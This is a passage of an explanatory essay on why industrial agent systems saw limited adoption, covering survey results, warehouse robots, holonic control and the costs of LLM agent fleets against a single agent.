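Leitão and Karnouskos asked 118 people how much they agreed with statements about industrial agents. Half worked at universities, about a quarter in industry, and another 8.5% in small and medium-sized companies. They heard about the survey through a technical committee on industrial agents and through conferences, workshops and mailing lists on the subject, so the respondents were mainly people who had already chosen to work with agents.

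Even in this group, engineers and developers were less confident in agents than managers were. Agents seemed a promising approach to 83% of managers and 69% of engineers and developers, while 72% of managers and 55% of engineers and developers agreed that agents were mature enough for productive use. The shares given for each profession imply that the group included only 18 managers and 29 engineers and developers, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

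The managers' answers on cost don't match DaimlerChrysler's explanation very well. Most (89%) thought maintenance and long-term support affected whether industry accepted agents, but only 56% thought the same about hardware. Among respondents with at least ten years of experience, 77% considered hardware costs important. Part of the difference may come from the kind of project people had in mind. Agents that plan production can run on an ordinary computer, whereas Production 2000+ needed a new plant.

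Opinions differed most on letting agents control equipment in real time. Only 23% of researchers thought agents could do this successfully, compared with 69% of engineers and developers. Compatibility with older equipment also seemed to matter more to people who had worked with it. About 60% of the more experienced respondents wanted agents to work with existing technology, compared with 33% of students (probably three out of nine).

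Among managers, 61% said that agents still had to prove their usefulness in practice, and only 17% thought that real installations had already shown a business benefit. These respondents had more reason than most to think well of agents, so their doubts are fairly strong evidence of a problem.

The survey can't show why a typical factory rejected agents, since few of the people who made those decisions would have been on the mailing lists. Studying plants that considered an agent system but bought something else would be more informative. Researchers could ask what each plant bought, what each option cost, and which risk determined the choice.

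### Where agents lasted

Agents did find regular users, mostly in work that didn't require new machinery. Leitão and Vrba list the best-known projects and classify each by how far it had got:

| Field | In industrial use | Industrial prototype | Laboratory or simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Logistics | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Direct control was less common than the number of manufacturing projects, seven, suggests. Four of them planned or scheduled production, including one at a Škoda engine plant. The fifth was Rockwell's steel mill, where agents only gave advice, and the sixth was a chip-making system connected to a simulated factory. Based on Leitão and Vrba's descriptions, only the seventh, Production 2000+, clearly had agents directing machines in a working plant.

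In logistics, agents scheduled cargo for a fleet of 46 oil supertankers, planned deliveries of industrial gas by truck, and assigned aircraft to gates for Southwest Airlines. A system for the European haulier ABX Logistics had a potential cost saving of 11.7%. Trucks can already drive to any customer, so the agents had many choices from the start, whereas a factory owner may first have to buy the spare machines and conveyors that create those choices. Hall and colleagues give the same reason for why agents were adopted faster in information technology.

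### Warehouse robots

Large fleets of cooperating machines have had their clearest commercial success in warehouses. Kiva Systems, an American company founded in 2003, built low robots that drive under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the items for an order. Amazon bought the company in 2012 for $775 million and announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot.

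Kiva's engineers described their software as a multi-agent system, but a central job manager decided which robot would fetch which shelf and which worker it would take it to. Each robot's own agent planned the route and carried out the trip. Work was divided in much the same way in Zambrano Rey's assembly cell, where a supervisor chose the machines and products found their own routes to them.

Amazon has since added more central coordination. When it announced its millionth robot, it also announced DeepFleet, an AI model trained on robot movement data. Amazon compared DeepFleet to a city's traffic management system and expected it to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Individual robots still have to sense obstacles and drive safely, but the company evidently sees value in predicting congestion across a whole warehouse.

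The investment was also easier to justify than DaimlerChrysler's. Workers in a conventional warehouse spend much of the day walking between shelves, and the robots remove that walking as soon as they start work, so the buyer doesn't have to guess whether the product range will change in five years. The warehouse also gains flexibility, because it can add robots one at a time and rearrange its shelves without rebuilding a conveyor.

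The warehouse fleets are evidence that companies will buy many semi-autonomous machines when the savings are immediate. They are weak evidence for heterarchy, because their designers kept work allocation centralized.

### Did the ideas survive under other names?

Some researchers argue that agents mostly continued under a different name rather than failing. A cyber-physical system combines physical equipment with software that monitors and controls it, usually over a network. Industry 4.0, a term that dates from 2011, refers to factories built from such systems. The book chapter *Industrial agents* describes a progression from holons to cyber-physical systems and presents agents as a suitable way to build the distributed control that Industry 4.0 needs.

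Derigent and colleagues compared holonic designs with ten features that earlier researchers expected of Industry 4.0, including real-time response, adaptability, connectivity and decentralized decision-making. Several correspond closely to properties that designers intended holons to have from the start, while others, such as security against cyberattacks, were not central to the early designs. Derigent and colleagues also mention later holonic applications in rail transport and in the production of radioactive medicines, so development continued after the first car plants.

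The features that cyber-physical systems share with holonic control don't show that factories now use holonic control. An owner could call two machines that constantly exchange data a cyber-physical system even if a central scheduler makes every decision. A stricter test is whether a machine's software can decline a job or agree with another machine on a change of plan. By that test, the vocabulary seems to have spread further than the control method.

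Recent work on holonic control also suggests that industrial adoption has been limited. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their 2026 system only in laboratories, and the Autoeuropa system that Leitao and Barbosa cite did not put agents in control of the whole shop floor.

Companies have quickly adopted industrial agents based on large language models for work ranging from engineering design to shop-floor control, partly because they are easier to build and maintain than earlier agents. An engineer can approve a part that an agent helped design, but an agent that controls a steel mill has the same problem with guarantees that Rockwell's agents had.

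### Barriers that LLM fleets have removed

An LLM agent fleet doesn't need conveyors, so a company can rent computing power for an afternoon, start thirty agents, and stop paying when they finish. This changes the break-even for flexibility, because the company doesn't have to buy it years in advance. If a new kind of task arrives in five years, the company can start a fleet then with the best model available, so it doesn't have to estimate *p* now.

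An agent fleet is cheap to try but can be expensive to keep using, because its agents use tokens on every run. Production 2000+ had roughly the opposite cost pattern, since a conveyor is a large one-time expense.

The shortage of programmers is also less of an obstacle, because people can describe a task to an LLM agent in ordinary language and the agent can write much of the software it needs. However, dividing work among many agents is still difficult. Cursor went through several designs before its coding fleet worked well, and Rockwell made three attempts at the ship's cooling system. In both cases, the engineers had to watch a design fail before they knew what to change.

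Connecting agents to other software has become easier too. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a common way for models to use tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, in 2025. Like FIPA's standards, these protocols specify how to make a request but don't fully define what it means. An agent that asks a sales system for "revenue" may get a figure with or without tax, even if both systems follow the protocol correctly.

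### Barriers that remain

Rockwell's valve agents each had a short list of rules that an engineer could read, and they always did the same thing in the same situation. LLM agents' behavior is harder to guarantee because they have no such list and may respond differently to the same request.

Testing can provide some assurance, but it takes many runs. To be 95% confident that its fleet fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a company would need about 3,000 independent test runs in a row without a failure. A fleet with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of passing that many (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Cursor's cheaper fleet cost $1,339 to rebuild a database program. At that price per run, the tests would cost about $4 million.

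The company may also have to repeat its tests whenever the model changes. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 about a year after releasing it, but factory owners expect a control system to last more than ten years. A company that builds a long-lived process around a fleet should budget for retesting it perhaps once a year, or use a model whose weights it can store and run itself.

Old software is a smaller barrier than old machinery was, because LLM agents can read outdated manuals and write programs that connect to existing systems. Giving them direct access is riskier, so Leitão and Vrba's advice to keep the existing controllers applies well here. A company's payment software probably already rejects duplicate invoices and requires a second signature for large amounts. If the fleet submits payments through that software, as employees do, those checks still apply even when an agent reasons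 badly.

Accountability remains a problem in both manufacturing control and AI agent fleets. *Towards trustworthy Cyber-physical Production Systems* describes people's confidence in agent-based production as a continuing difficulty and proposes a way to hold agents accountable. Suppose a fleet pays a supplier twice. The planner assumed that an invoice was new, a worker paid it without checking last month's records, and a reviewer checked only that the amount matched. All three made mistakes, so no single agent is clearly at fault, and none of them can lose a job or pay damages. The company is responsible for the error, so it needs a named person who approved the fleet's limits and a log that shows which agent made each decision and what information it used.

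Logs help find the cause of such errors afterwards, but a buyer can't use them to predict how often the errors will happen. The steel mill's owner had the same problem, and so let the agents advise and an operator decide. Companies can do the same with LLM agents if they have enough people to read the advice.

### The single agent as the cheaper alternative

DaimlerChrysler chose gantry loaders because they gave most of the benefit for less money. For many tasks, the equivalent today is one strong LLM agent. By Anthropic's estimates, a team of agents uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and on most of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, teams did little or no better.

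The main exception was financial analysis, so its success rates make a useful example. Suppose a single agent's attempt costs $1 and that of a team with an orchestrator costs $3.75, and the company repeats the task until it gets a correct answer. Someone or something has to check each answer, so the average cost is:

cost per correct answer = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

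| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $1.00 | $3.75 |
| Success rate | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Cost per correct answer if checking is free | $2.87 | $5.94 |
| Cost per correct answer if checking costs $15 | $46 | $30 |

The single agent costs half as much as the team if a program can check each answer for almost nothing. If an analyst spends fifteen minutes checking each answer at $60 an hour, the team is about a third cheaper, because the analyst reads fewer wrong answers. The two cost the same when a check costs about $2.40.

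This calculation favors the single agent by assuming that each new attempt has the same chance of success. In reality, an agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again. The calculation also assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. Where a team succeeds less often than a single agent and costs more, as in Kim and colleagues' crafting task, the team is not worthwhile no matter what checking costs.

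The choice of model can matter more than the choice between one agent and many. Cursor's fleet cost almost eight times as much with GPT-5.5 in every role as with a strong planner and cheap workers. A company that compares an expensive fleet with a single agent may therefore reject fleets because of the models it chose more than because of coordination. A fair comparison is between the best fleet and the best single agent for the same money.

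Speed is the strongest economic argument for a large fleet. If all 10,000 agents in OpenAI's successful group worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work. It might have finished far sooner because it wouldn't have duplicated other agents' efforts, but few customers could have waited even a decade. At around $15 million, such a run makes sense only if the result is extremely valuable or needed very soon.

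Tasks at the other end of the scale are ones a company repeats thousands of times with little variation. Paying an agent to reason through every repetition may be as wasteful as building three conveyors for two product variants. If every supplier's invoice has the same layout, one agent can write a program to process them, and the company can use an agent again when a supplier changes the form.
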